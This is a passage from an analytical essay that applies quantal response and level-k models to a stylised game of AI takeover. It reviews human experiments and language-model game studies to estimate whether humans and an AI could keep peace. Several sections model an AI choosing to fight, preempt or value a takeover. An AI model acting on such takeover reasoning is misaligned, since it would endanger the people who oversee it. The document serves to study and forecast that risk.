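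Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend τ = 1.12 and λ = 0.20 for the quantal cognitive hierarchy model, with payoffs in US cents. That value of τ implies that a third of players are at level 0, although many researchers assume that almost nobody is. Wright and Leyton-Brown accept that such a high share could mean the model is wrong. But they also found many level-0 players when they used models that allow for errors separately, and they think we should take seriously the possibility that many people don't think about the other side.

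Another estimate relevant to trust comes from the quantal level-k model, in which level-1 players had a precision of 0.16 but level-2 players behaved as if it were only 0.05. People who underrated an AI in this way would preempt more often in the test game. Wright and Leyton-Brown suspect, as Stahl and Wilson did, that level-2 players' low estimate partly reflects their allowing for level-0 players, which would also make preemption more frequent.

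### Ninety thousand choices

Researchers had picked the games in those datasets, often to make a point about a theory. For *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) instead generated 2,416 two-by-two games by computer. They collected 93,460 choices from online participants, who each played 20 games against changing opponents without feedback between games.

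They also trained a neural network to predict the choices directly from the payoffs, with no theory of how people reason, to estimate how predictable the choices were. They then scored each model's "completeness" from 0% (no better than random guessing) to 100% (as good as the network). The table combines results from the published article with the fuller comparison in the study's 2024 preprint.

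| Model | Completeness |
| --- | --- |
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| QRE | 76.5% |
| Level 2 with logit errors | 76.5% |
| QRE with risk aversion and a separate belief about the opponent's errors | 86% |
| Level 2 with the same two additions | 86% |
| The same level-2 model, with errors that vary by game | 96% |

QRE and level 2 predict people's behaviour equally well in both versions, so an analyst can't choose between them by their general predictive accuracy. The two models can still lead to different conclusions about whether peace is possible.

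Zhu and colleagues find that the largest remaining improvement came from letting the size of people's errors depend on the game, which mattered more than letting their beliefs about other people's errors vary. People made smaller errors when one equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoff. They made larger errors when their own payoffs varied widely and when a chain of best responses took longer to settle. In a second experiment with 500 new games, people took longer over games that were complex by these measures and said they were less sure of their choices.

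In the test game, peace gives both sides their highest payoff, which should make the game easier. But the human's payoffs range from 3 to −7 and the chain of best responses never settles, which should make it harder. A value of λ averaged over thousands of games could therefore be too high or too low for this one.

The second experiment still gives some support for borrowing parameters. With parameters fitted to the first experiment, the improved level-2 model explained 81% of the variation in how people chose in the new games, compared with 26% for Nash equilibrium and 92% for the neural network. But the new games came from the same generator and the new participants from the same website, so this was about the easiest possible test of transfer.

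### An attacker and a defender

Few of these games resemble a conflict. Holt and Palfrey tested one that does, in which an attacker plays against a defender who loses whatever the attacker gains. These are the attacker's payoffs in one version.

| | Defender guards against method 1 | Defender guards against method 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Attacker uses method 1** | 6 | 12 |
| **Attacker uses method 2** | 7 | 4 |

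In a second version, the payoff from method 1 is 4 lower against each defence, at 2 or 8. Nash equilibrium still predicts that attackers will use method 1 as often as in the first version.

To see why, let α be the chance that the attacker uses method 1. If either guard were clearly better, the defender would always choose it and the attacker would exploit this, so in equilibrium both guards must lose the same amount:

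6α + 7(1 − α) = 12α + 4(1 − α).

This gives α = 1/3. In the weaker version the equation is 2α + 7(1 − α) = 8α + 4(1 − α), and α is again 1/3. Guarding against the wrong method leaves the defender worse off by the same amount in both versions, so the attacker has to mix the two methods in the same proportions. Only the defender's behaviour changes, with the defender guarding against method 1 in 44% of cases when that method is weak and 89% when it is strong.

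A third version halves method 1's payoffs from 6 and 12 to 3 and 6. The Nash prediction is even stranger in this case, because attackers should use method 1 less often when its payoffs are higher, 33% of the time with the original payoffs compared with 50% with the halved ones.

Holt and Palfrey ran the game with 96 students at the University of Virginia. Each student played 20 rounds of the strong version and 20 of one of the weaker ones, always with the same partner and in the same role. One payoff unit was worth 10 cents. The instructions didn't mention attacks or defences.

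| Method 1 pays | Attacker uses it: observed | Nash | QRE | Defender guards against it: observed | Nash | QRE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 or 8 | 33% | 33% | 36% | 59% | 44% | 54% |
| 6 or 12 (same students) | 59% | 33% | 59% | 81% | 89% | 83% |
| 3 or 6 | 49% | 50% | 41% | 34% | 33% | 42% |
| 6 or 12 (same students) | 63% | 33% | 59% | 83% | 89% | 83% |

In both comparisons, strengthening method 1 made attackers use it more. In the first, 18 of the 24 attackers increased their use of it. Defenders reacted to the stronger attack, but less than they would have in a Nash equilibrium, so it remained advantageous. The QRE column, which uses a single λ of 0.7 for everyone, captures this pattern.

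QRE did not predict behaviour better than Nash in every case. When method 1 had a payoff of 3 or 6, the Nash prediction was within a percentage point of both sides' behaviour, while QRE was off by 8 points for both. QRE's advantage comes almost entirely from the strong version, where the two theories' predictions for the attacker differ most.

Holt and Palfrey also estimated the payoffs of method 2 from the students' choices, as if they didn't know the true values were 7 and 4. QRE gave 7.1 and 3.7, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Nash equilibrium gave 7.6 and 3.1, which is too far off to be chance. An analyst who assumes perfect play can therefore get an opponent's payoffs wrong even with plenty of data. The λ of 0.7 came from a fit that used the true payoffs, but estimating λ together with the hidden payoffs gave nearly the same value.

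This is good evidence that errors depend on payoffs and that opponents respond to each other's errors. It is weaker evidence about whether peace can last despite those errors, because the attacker in this game has to attack. The students could also learn about their partner over 40 rounds, which neither side could do in a first confrontation between humans and an AI.

Other research suggests that some counterintuitive predictions of Nash equilibrium hold. Holt and Palfrey describe a study by Blair, Christensen and Gibilisco of rebel attacks on oil facilities in Africa. In theory, the government should guard the most valuable site most heavily, so the rebels should attack it less often than ordinary pipelines. The data roughly match this prediction. *The Paradox of Misaligned Profiling*, by Holt, Kydd and colleagues, studies the same logic at a security checkpoint. Defenders search the types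 of people who would make the most reliable attackers, so attackers have a reason to send somebody else.

QRE makes the same prediction about the rebels only if they are precise enough. In a two-site version where the main site is worth twice as much as the other and λ is 1, the rebels attack the main site slightly more than half the time.

### Striking first with nothing to gain

The fear that drives both sides to fight in the test game also appears in the laboratory. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) had pairs of people build up earnings over many rounds. In any round, a player could "deactivate" the other, who lost everything earned so far, most of what they could earn later, and the power to strike back. The attacker gained no money, so two players who cared only about money, and trusted each other to care only about money, would never strike.

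Many players attacked anyway, up to 80% of them in one condition, according to *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019). Abbink and de Haan compared four versions of the game and found no sign that people attacked out of pure nastiness, but found that they strongly feared others would attack. Trust, when it developed, reduced hostility considerably. In *The Preemptive Strike Game*, Simunovic likewise found that people would pay to attack in what they saw as self-defence, even though they would have earned more by doing nothing.

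This result supports QRE only in part. The model explains how a small chance of a senseless attack can make many people strike in self-defence. But it also assumes that players have correct beliefs, and people here seem to have started out fearing senseless attackers who hardly existed. Once most people strike out of fear, the fear of being attacked is justified, so someone who saw only the later choices might conclude that everyone's beliefs had been correct from the start.

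Abbink and colleagues' 2019 experiment added weapons. In each of 12 rounds, a player could buy a "rocket" for AU$1 and could strike for AU$1.50. A strike ruined whichever side had fewer rockets, or both sides if they had equal numbers. For players who care only about money, the only equilibrium is to buy nothing and never strike.

The experimenters changed one feature at a time. Giving one side a head start of half a rocket greatly raised the rate of strikes. When neither side could see how many rockets the other had, strikes became much rarer, although people still bought about as many rockets. An attacker who doesn't know which side is stronger risks destroying itself. If people treat an AI the same way, uncertainty about its strength could deter an early attack on it, and a clear human advantage could encourage one.

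In another version, the players earned their money by bargaining with each other, and a strike ended the bargaining. This made strikes less likely, as Salib and Goldstein would hope, but didn't necessarily prevent an arms race.

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) studied the commitment problem that Goldstein expects as AI grows stronger. In their experiment, a rising power makes two successive offers to a declining power, which can accept or fight. The rising power's chance of winning a fight increases between the offers. People fought less when the shift in power was small, when the rising side could commit to a later offer, and when the two sides could communicate. To this extent, people responded to the factors that matter in Fearon's account of rational war.

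Imperfect players can also be more peaceful than perfect ones, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In Carrillo and Palfrey's *The Compromise Game* (2008), each player privately knows its own strength and can fight or compromise. If either fights, the stronger one wins. The strongest players have good reason to fight, so anyone who offers a compromise is probably not one of them. That gives the next strongest players a reason to fight too, and the same reasoning applies to each weaker group, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to fight. In the experiment, people still often compromised.

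### Crises and real wars

In most of these experiments both sides know the payoffs, but a government and an AI would each have to infer the other's goals from its actions. Tingley and Wang (2010), in *Belief Updating in Sequential Games of Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, tested whether people can do this in a model of an international crisis. One player decides whether to start a dispute. If the other resists, the first must fight or back down. Part of each player's payoff from war is private, and the other can only guess it. In the notation of their supplementary material, the first player should fight at the last step if W<sub>1</sub> + μ<sub>1</sub> is greater than B<sub>1</sub>, where W<sub>1</sub> is the known part of its payoff from war, μ<sub>1</sub> is the private part and B<sub>1</sub> is its payoff from backing down.

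If backing down brings a large loss, only a player who is fairly willing to fight should start a dispute, so starting one reveals more about the player. Tingley and Wang varied the size of this loss and paid people for accurate estimates of their opponent's type. People changed their estimates in the direction the theory predicts, but not by enough. In the version of the test game in which the AI sees the human's decision, a show of trust should therefore change the AI's beliefs about the human, but perhaps by less than a model that assumes correct beliefs would predict.

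The political scientist Curtis Signorino also fitted QRE to real wars, in *Strategic Interaction and the Statistical Analysis of International Conflict* (1999). Political scientists usually regressed the outbreak of war on facts about the two countries, such as their military strength. Signorino pointed out that this ignores what each side expects the other to do. A country with a very strong army may rarely fight because nobody dares to challenge it, and a very weak one may rarely fight because it gives in. If most wars involve countries in between, a regression that only tests whether war becomes steadily more or less likely as strength increases may show no effect.

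Signorino instead modelled the sequence of moves. Each state followed a logit rule, which made it more likely to choose an action the higher the payoff it expected, and it allowed for the other state's errors when forming those expectations. On simulated data, ordinary regression led to wrong conclusions about what caused war, but this model did not. Signorino then used it to re-examine an influential game-theoretic model of war by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman, and found at best modest support for their model.

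The method requires strong assumptions about who the players are, in what order they move, and which measurable facts determine their payoffs. Because the logit formula multiplies λ by the payoffs, researchers can't estimate the two separately from the data. They therefore can't take a λ from the history of war and apply it to a conflict with an AI. Holt and Palfrey avoided this problem in their experiment because they knew some of the payoffs in cents.

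Many such models also assume that a state's errors at different points in a crisis are independent, as if a different person made each decision. In *Knowing One's Future Preferences*, Bas, Signorino and Whang combine this approach with models in which a single decision-maker acts throughout, so that an early move reveals something about later ones. For an AI, too, the total risk of an attack over many steps depends heavily on whether its errors are independent.

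### Borrowing parameters

Applying these results to a human authority facing an AI requires assuming that people who think two steps ahead in one game do so in another. Wright and Leyton-Brown report that several studies found people's levels of reasoning surprisingly stable, but these studies mostly compared similar games.

Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) ran a harder test in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, estimating each person's level in two different families of games. People's levels in one family weren't correlated with their levels in the other. Even the ranking of people didn't carry over, so knowing that Ann thought further ahead than Bob in one family didn't help predict which of them would do so in the other. Levels were fairly consistent across games within one family but not within the other. Separate tests of strategic reasoning generally didn't predict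 people's levels either.

This counts against testing a particular official or AI system on guessing games to predict what they would do in a confrontation. It matters less for predictions about a whole population, since the share of people at each level could stay the same even if individuals move between levels. But the population averages vary too. Wright and Leyton-Brown's median estimate of τ was 1.43 in one of Stahl and Wilson's datasets and below 1 in most of the others. In the four games with more than five actions per player, the median was 0.22.

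A precision estimated in one study has worked in another at least once. Holt and Palfrey describe a project by Yang and colleagues to place patrols at the eight entrances of Los Angeles airport. Yang and colleagues took a precision (λ) of 0.76 from an earlier study, used it to predict how imperfect attackers would choose among the entrances, and planned the best defence against those choices. They then paid 40 people online to play the attacker. In most cases this plan stopped more attacks than plans based on other models of the attacker. However, the attackers in this test were people playing for small sums in a game much like the one that λ came from.

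A borrowed λ also has to be converted to the right units. Wright and Leyton-Brown's 0.20 applies to payoffs in cents. Holt and Palfrey's 0.7 applies to payoffs in units of 10 cents, so it is equivalent to 0.07 for payoffs in cents, about a third as large. The two figures come from different models and aren't strictly comparable, but the choice between them affects the result. The test game has a peaceful QRE only if λ is above about 2.1 per point, which requires a point to be worth more than about 10 cents with the first figure or about 30 cents with the second. Neither experiment shows how many cents to assign to a takeover.

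## Measuring a language model's noise and depth of reasoning

Estimates from people can stand in for the human side of the test game, but the AI side needs separate estimates. Language models are easier to test repeatedly than people, although the results are hard to interpret. A researcher can give the same system the same game thousands of times, and the system can't learn from earlier rounds or get bored with them unless the prompt includes them.

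### From repeated choices to an estimate

The researcher chooses some games, describes each one in a prompt with its payoffs, and records what the language model chooses in many separate runs. A behavioural model such as QRE or the cognitive hierarchy gives each action *j* a probability *p*<sub>*j*</sub>, which depends on unknown parameters such as λ and τ. If the system chose action *j* a total of *c*<sub>*j*</sub> times, the log-likelihood is

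ln *L* = Σ *c*<sub>*j*</sub> ln *p*<sub>*j*</sub>(λ, τ).

The estimates are the values of λ and τ that make this as large as possible. The researcher checks them by using them to predict choices in games not used in the fit.

Take the version of the test game in which the AI sees that the human has trusted it, so that it gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by fighting. Suppose it fights in 4 of 30 runs. The logit formula gives fighting a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(2λ)), and the likelihood is highest where this equals 4/30, at λ = ln(26/4) / 2, or about 0.94. Thirty runs leave a wide margin of error, and any λ from about 0.4 to 1.6 is compatible with the result. (This example and the later test-game figures are calculations from the payoffs, not published results.)

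If the AI never attacks in 30 runs, the likelihood keeps rising as λ grows, so there is no finite estimate. The runs only rule out a λ below about 1.1. If both sides have the same λ, the test game has a peaceful QRE only when λ is above about 2.1. It would take about 200 runs without an attack to show that the AI's λ is that high, and about 30,000 such runs to show that it is at least 4.6, which keeps the risk of an attack below 1% over 100 steps.

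### Temperature and precision

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. It gives each candidate a score *z* and picks it with a probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. This has the same form as the logit formula, but 1/*T* equals λ only when the gap in scores equals the gap in payoffs. Suppose a model scores "cooperate" 2 higher than "fight", and cooperating also pays 2 points more. The model cooperates 73% of the time at a temperature of 2, 88% at 1 and 98% at 0.5. From these rates, an analyst would estimate λ at 0.5, 1 and 2 respectively.

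A language model's scores for its possible actions aren't payoffs. If a takeover became more valuable to the AI but its scores stayed the same, its choices wouldn't be following payoffs at any temperature. A model that scores the worse action higher also chooses it more reliably at a low temperature, which no positive λ can describe. Temperature corresponds even less closely to λ in models that reason in writing before they answer, because it affects every word of the reasoning.

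A language model's temperature setting can have little effect on how much its choices vary. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Po Han Teo had models play a game won by the guess closest to two thirds of the average guess. The largest model guessed 44.44 at every temperature from 0.2 to 1.3, with almost no variation. Outside researchers also may not control the temperature. Zhang and Sarkar requested a temperature of 0.2 for every model they tested, but they warn that the companies serving the models may ignore the setting.

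### Twenty-two models in thirteen games

*LLM Strategic Reasoning* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) fitted truncated QRE to 22 language models in 13 games, with 30 runs per game. In truncated QRE, a level-*k* player has a precision of γ*k*, and τ is the average level. The models included OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1. Newer systems have overtaken all three, so the estimates are now mainly of historical interest. The method is still worth examining because later forecasts would need something like it.

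These are the estimates of τ for three of the strongest models in three of the games.

| | Competitive game | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 4.74 | 2.80 | 0.14 |
| o3-mini | 1.31 | 3.55 | 3.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 | 3.55 | 2.72 |

τ is not a stable property of a model, since the numbers within a row can differ widely. The estimates for o1 imply almost five steps of reasoning in one game and hardly any in another, and R1 has the opposite pattern.

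Part of the problem is that Jia and colleagues fitted τ and γ separately for each game. In a symmetric game with two actions, a model's choices give only one number, how often it picked the first action, and many pairs of τ and γ can reproduce it. For example, if a model defects in 80% of runs of the prisoner's dilemma, a τ of 0.92 with no errors above level 0 fits as well as a τ of 3 with a γ of 0.4. Fitting one pair of values to several games at once would narrow down the possible pairs.

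Some of the estimates of τ contain no information about depth of reasoning. If γ is zero, players at every level choose at random, so τ has no effect on the predictions. For GLM-4, the fitted γ is zero in twelve of the thirteen games and the fit is no better than random guessing, yet the published values of τ for those twelve games range from 0.17 to 1.49. In one game of incomplete information, several models share the highest τ, 4.225, but three of them (o1, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3 Opus) have a γ of zero.

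The prompt also affected the estimates. When Jia and colleagues asked the models to explain their reasoning step by step, Claude 3 Opus's τ in the competitive game rose from 1.13 to 4.26, while GPT-4o's fell from 1.54 to 0.51. GPT-4o's τ was 0.27 higher on average when the prompt described a female decision-maker instead of a male one. Each estimate therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, and the same model might behave differently when a company deploys it with other instructions.

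### What o1's low score means

The τ of 0.14 for o1 in the prisoner's dilemma could mean that o1 hardly reasoned about the game or that it prefers to cooperate. The payoffs, in thousands, are the same as in Salib and Goldstein's first game, so each side gets 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 5 or 0 if only one defects. A model that adds 70% of the other player's payoff to its own will always cooperate, however deeply it reasons. Truncated QRE doesn't include such a preference, so its closest fit to that model is random choice. A model that cooperates 45% of the time gets a τ of about 0.1.

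The other numbers Jia and colleagues report for o1 contradict both explanations. A τ of 0.14 implies that 87% of o1's choices were random and that it defected in about 57% of runs. With that mixture, the average log-likelihood for a pair of players can't be higher than about −1.14. The reported figure is −0.023, where 0 is perfect prediction and −1.386 is random guessing. Two other models, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0, have exactly the same fit and γ in this game, but τ values of 3.35 and 2.46.

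If the reported fit is correct, o1 must have made the same choice almost every time. Truncated QRE can predict such consistency only if that choice was defection, and the τ of 0.14 would then be a numerical or reporting error. Data on how often each model chose each action would settle the matter, but Jia and colleagues don't report it. They also told the models in the prompt to maximise their own number, which would discourage a model from acting on a preference for cooperation.

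Even without such an error, τ wouldn't measure depth here, because every level above 0 prefers to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. Once γ is high, a model that defects 90% of the time gets a τ of 1.6 and one that defects 99% of the time gets 3.9, but the difference between them is in how consistently they defect.

In the assurance game, a high τ predicts the safe action of not cooperating, though it is easy to misread as willingness to cooperate. Jia and colleagues suggest that R1 does well in cooperative games because its training rewarded mutual benefit. But in this game each side gets 8 if both cooperate and 5 if neither does, and if only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 7. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile only if the other side is more than 83% likely to cooperate too, so a level-1 player, who expects random play, chooses the safe action, and so do players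 at every higher level. With the fitted values for o3-mini, the behavioural model predicts the safe action 99% of the time. In a version where mutual cooperation pays 20, cooperating is the best response to random play, so a high τ predicts cooperation.

Jia and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning. Several researchers sorted it by style without knowing which model had produced it. They found that o1 nearly always chose the action whose worst possible outcome was best, sometimes assuming that the other player wanted to hurt it. R1 assumed that the other player would pursue its own payoff, and o3-mini mostly tried to predict the other player's move. Longer reasoning wasn't associated with a higher τ. R1 wrote the most in the competitive game, about 11,000 words or word parts per run, and got its lowest score there.

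This kind of evidence may be more useful than τ for forecasting a conflict. In the test game, an AI that cooperates could receive as little as 0, while one that fights receives at least 0.5. An AI that reasoned as o1 did would fight even if nearly certain that the human would trust it. An analyst who saw only its choices would probably conclude that it expected preemption.

### Depth in other models

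Liu and colleagues used more games per estimate. In their benchmark, CHBench, six language models made 14,400 choices in fifteen two-player games. Liu and colleagues fitted both level-k with errors and the cognitive hierarchy to these choices. When the language models saw no earlier rounds and had no help, their average levels ranged from 0.66 to 1.13 in the level-k fit and from 0.44 to 1.25 in the cognitive hierarchy fit. Wright and Leyton-Brown's estimates for humans, 0.70 to 0.76, are within both ranges, although the games were different.

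The choice of behavioural model affected how the language models ranked. Llama-3.1-70B came first under level-k with 1.13 but third under the cognitive hierarchy with 0.75. Liu and colleagues considered only levels 0 to 3 because adding higher levels barely improved the fit. Their method therefore couldn't have found a language model that reasoned five steps ahead.

Showing the models the results of earlier rounds raised the estimated level of all six. They did not necessarily reason more deeply, since a player who has watched an opponent for twenty rounds can respond well without working out how the opponent thinks. Letting a model discuss the game with a second copy of itself lowered the estimate for five of the six under both fits and raised it only for DeepSeek's model.

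Kader and Lee found higher levels with a different family of games. When they repeated a well-known set of guessing games, models trained to reason were at about level 3 and people were below level 2, according to Zhang and Sarkar's summary. Unlike most of the games in the other two studies, these were designed to separate levels.

Teo asked what determines a model's level. He used six sizes of one model family, Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). He combined these with different temperatures, prompts and training stages to make 360 settings. In the guessing game, larger models generally guessed lower, which suggests deeper reasoning. But two of the six sizes did not fit this pattern, and the other four would fall in the right order by chance one time in 24.

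One of the exceptions is the model that kept guessing 44.44. That is less than one step of reasoning from the usual level-0 guess of 50. But someone who starts from 100, the highest number allowed, and takes two thirds twice also gets 44.44, so the model could be taking two steps from an unusual starting point. The guess alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Teo's second game was a public goods game in which four players each have 20 tokens per round. Every token a player puts into a common pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so the contributor loses 0.6. Teo told each model the others' average contribution and measured how strongly the model's own contribution followed it. The largest model matched others' contributions about as closely as people do, and the smaller models matched them less closely. Teo treats closer matching as a sign of deeper reasoning. However,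 a player who wants only tokens should contribute nothing whatever the others do, so closer matching looks more like a preference for reciprocity.

When the game lasted ten rounds, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while average contributions rose slightly for models of every size. The largest model contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but it hardly ever cut its contribution in a round that the prompt described as the last. Teo concludes that these models recall a way of playing associated with a type of game instead of working out what to do in each round. This may not hold for more capable models, which defect in the last round in work by Affonso that Teo cites.

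If an AI system did play this way, it would expect a human attack as much after a long record of restraint as after a record of preemption. The spirals of fear in the earlier models occur only when each player's expectations respond to the other's.

Raising the temperature didn't give the Qwen models the human mixture of reasoning levels, but Teo got closer to the human spread by pooling models with different settings. This may not matter for a forecast about one AI system, which doesn't have to resemble a population. But in that case, a Poisson distribution of levels is an odd choice, because it can't describe a system that always reasons exactly two steps ahead.

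### Games that give each level its own action

Players at different levels of reasoning often choose the same action, so Zhang and Sarkar built four games in which they choose different ones. The easiest to follow is a modified 11–20 game. Two players each choose a whole number from 50 to 70 and receive that many points. A player whose number is exactly 2 below the other's gets 24 extra points, and one whose number is exactly 1 below gets 8 extra.

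A level-0 player ignores the other side and picks 70. A level-1 player picks 68, for a total of 92, a level-2 player picks 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10. But a model could reach the right answer by subtracting 2 for each level, without reasoning through each one.

Zhang and Sarkar designed the Ring 11–20 game to prevent this. Five players sit in a circle, and each picks a number from 1 to 20 and earns that many points. A player earns 10 more for being exactly 3 below the left neighbour and 3 more for being exactly 7 above the right neighbour. The choices from level 0 to level 3 are 20, 17, 14 and 11. A level-4 player expects both neighbours to pick 11. Subtracting 3 again would mean picking 8 and earning 18 points, but picking 18 earns 21 because it is exactly 7 above 11. Levels 5 to 9 pick 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. Each level from 0 to 9 therefore has a different number, and a model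 that keeps subtracting 3 gives the wrong answer at level 4.

The other two games are an auction and a bargaining game. In the auction, each side bids from 0 to 10 and the higher bidder wins 12. Both sides pay their bids, win or lose. In the bargaining game, called Nash demand, each side asks for part of a prize of 20. If the two demands add up to more than 20, the side that asked for less gets 80% of its demand and the other side gets nothing.

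Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro against opponents from level 0 to level 9. In one condition they described the opponent's level to the model, and in the other they showed it only 30 of the opponent's past choices. The table gives the range, across the four models, of how often a model picked exactly the right number.

| Game | Told the opponent's level | Shown past choices |
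| --- | --- | --- |
| Modified 11–20 | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Auction | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Nash demand | 49–88% | 1–3% |
| Ring 11–20 | 41–87% | 55–66% |

When told the opponent's level of reasoning, the models could follow chains of reasoning far longer than people usually do. Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest scores in all four games, mostly because it miscounted the steps and stopped one short, although the individual steps were correct. The miscounting began with opponents at level 4, where the prompts also changed from describing the opponent's reasoning to naming its level, so the new wording may have caused the error.

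Zhang and Sarkar conclude that accuracy drops sharply when a model has to infer the opponent's level from past choices. But a calculation from their payoffs suggests that much of the drop comes from how they scored the answers. They generated those choices with a logit rule, so the opponents made errors. In the Nash demand game, a level-1 opponent should ask for 19, and the scoring accepts only 18 as the right reply. At the precision they used, this opponent asks for 19 only 41% of the time and usually asks for a little less otherwise. Asking for 18 against it earns 5.9 on average, while asking for 15 earns 10.5, so the scoring would mark a model wrong if it made the best use of the data.

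The same thing happens in the auction. The expected answer against a level-1 opponent is a bid of 2, but a bid of 3 earns more. This fits the models' errors, since their answers were within one level of the expected answer in 78–90% of trials. In the modified 11–20 game, the opponent's errors are rarer and the models did well. Most of their failures there were against level-9 opponents, where they picked 70 instead of the expected 50 in 64 of 80 trials. But 70 was the better choice, because 50 earns only about 68 on average against an opponent who makes errors.

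So the low scores are weak evidence that these models can't learn from an opponent's behaviour. The models may instead have responded to how the opponent actually played, like the "worldly" players that Stahl and Wilson described. Such an AI in the test game would base its decision on how often humans had preempted in the past, and its level of reasoning wouldn't help predict its choice.

### Games that models already know

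Many of the games in these studies appear in textbooks, so a model may recall an answer instead of working it out. Zhang and Sarkar cite two studies that tested for this. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie et al., 2026) replaced named games with randomly generated payoffs, and the models' performance fell sharply. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis et al., 2026) changed the payoffs of familiar games in a way that changed the equilibrium, but the models often kept playing the textbook strategy.

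Liu and colleagues argue that their classic games avoid this problem because a prisoner's dilemma can have many different payoffs. But their prisoner's dilemma uses the most familiar payoffs, 5, 3, 1 and 0, and so does Jia and colleagues'. Eleven of Liu and colleagues' fifteen games are randomly generated, which is a better safeguard.

Memorised answers would distort the estimates in both directions. A model that has memorised defection as the rational choice in a prisoner's dilemma will look deep and precise, although it has not reasoned about its opponent. If it still defects after the payoffs change so that defecting is no longer the best choice, it will look careless or irrational. An analyst could learn little from either estimate about a confrontation with no textbook solution.

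### Payoffs, beliefs or noise

Even in a new game, the same choices can have several explanations. Suppose an AI in the test game fights in 40% of runs and cannot see what the human has chosen. The logit formula gives this rate for a very erratic AI that expects the human to trust it (λ = 0.2), for a fairly precise AI that puts the chance of preemption at 75% (λ = 3.2), and for a precise AI that expects trust but values a takeover at 2.9 points instead of 1 (λ = 4.1).

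An analyst can tell the three apart by changing the game. The table shows how often each system would fight if it became certain that the human would trust it, and how often it would fight if a takeover were worth one point less.

| Reason for fighting | Now | Certain of trust | Takeover worth 1 less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erratic choices | 40% | 40% | 35% |
| Fear of preemption | 40% | 0.2% | 23% |
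| Values a takeover | 40% | 40% | 1% |

The table can also help humans choose a policy. A credible promise not to preempt would almost stop the second system from fighting but wouldn't affect the other two. Making a takeover less valuable would work best on the third. A human authority that had measured only the 40% wouldn't know which policy to choose.

Researchers can also ask the model what it expects the other side to do. Zhang and Sarkar had another AI model extract the expected action from the first model's written reasoning, without seeing the game's correct answer or the first model's choice. When the models knew the opponent's level, the depth of their stated expectations closely matched the depth of their choices. Comparing expectations with choices lets researchers tell a wrong belief from a failure to act on a correct one. The evidence isn't conclusive, though. Zhang and Sarkar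 note that other researchers have found models explaining answers they had already chosen.

The payoff scale is harder to deal with, because a point in a prompt has no agreed value to a language model, whereas a person in an experiment knows what 10 cents is worth. Jia and colleagues' competitive game also has a version with almost exactly double the payoffs. If each model had a fixed precision per point, γ would be the same in both versions. But GPT-4o's γ fell from 1.49 to 0.60, and γ for o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 fell by nearly as much. Given the problems with these fits, this is only a hint that larger numbers don't make models' choices less noisy.

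When generating opponents' choices, Zhang and Sarkar avoid the problem by rescaling payoffs so that the worst available result counts as 0 and the best as 1. The same value of λ can then be used in different games. But this assumes that choices depend only on relative payoffs, so that a system would be as careless when a takeover is at stake as when a few points are. With unscaled payoffs and a fixed λ, the logit formula implies instead that a system makes fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. An analyst could test both assumptions by giving a model the same new game with its payoffs multiplied by 10, 100 and 1,000.

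Despite these difficulties, researchers can still test whether a model's choices in some games predict its choices in others. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos studied more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. After calibrating their method for a model on only 5 to 10 scenarios, they predicted its behaviour in other scenarios, explaining about half of the variation on average and 70% in the best case. The same instruction to be rational moved some models in opposite directions, so an analyst would have to calibrate each model separately, using the instructions it will have in use.

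## How language models behave in games of conflict

Most of the games in the last section were abstract because they were designed to measure random error or depth of reasoning. Other researchers have given language models games about attack, threats and restraint, often with a story about rival governments or companies. Random error, shallow reasoning and unusual preferences could each explain the results of these games too, and when there is a story, so could role-play. A model told to act as the leader of a nuclear power may choose what it thinks such a leader would choose, which may differ from what it would do in its own situation.

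### Cooperation when attacking pays more

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The prompts contained only payoffs, neutral labels such as "Option J", and the history of earlier rounds, with no story. The models scored similarly on coordination and depth of reasoning, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in prisoner's dilemmas played once, according to the surveys of experiments that Affonso cites.

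In a game of ten rounds, a selfish player may cooperate early on so that the other side keeps cooperating. The last round is more informative about whether a player is selfish, because the other side cannot retaliate afterwards.

| | All rounds | Round 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | under 3% |

In round 10, the last round, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Regular QRE therefore predicts cooperation less than half the time, and level-k with a random level 0 predicts it at most half the time. Three Claude models cooperated in 56% to 59% of last rounds, slightly more than either theory allows. A preference for cooperating would explain this. Affonso can't rule out that these models just weren't inclined to reason backwards from the end of the game, but the last round requires no backward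 reasoning, only recognising from the prompt that the game has ten rounds.

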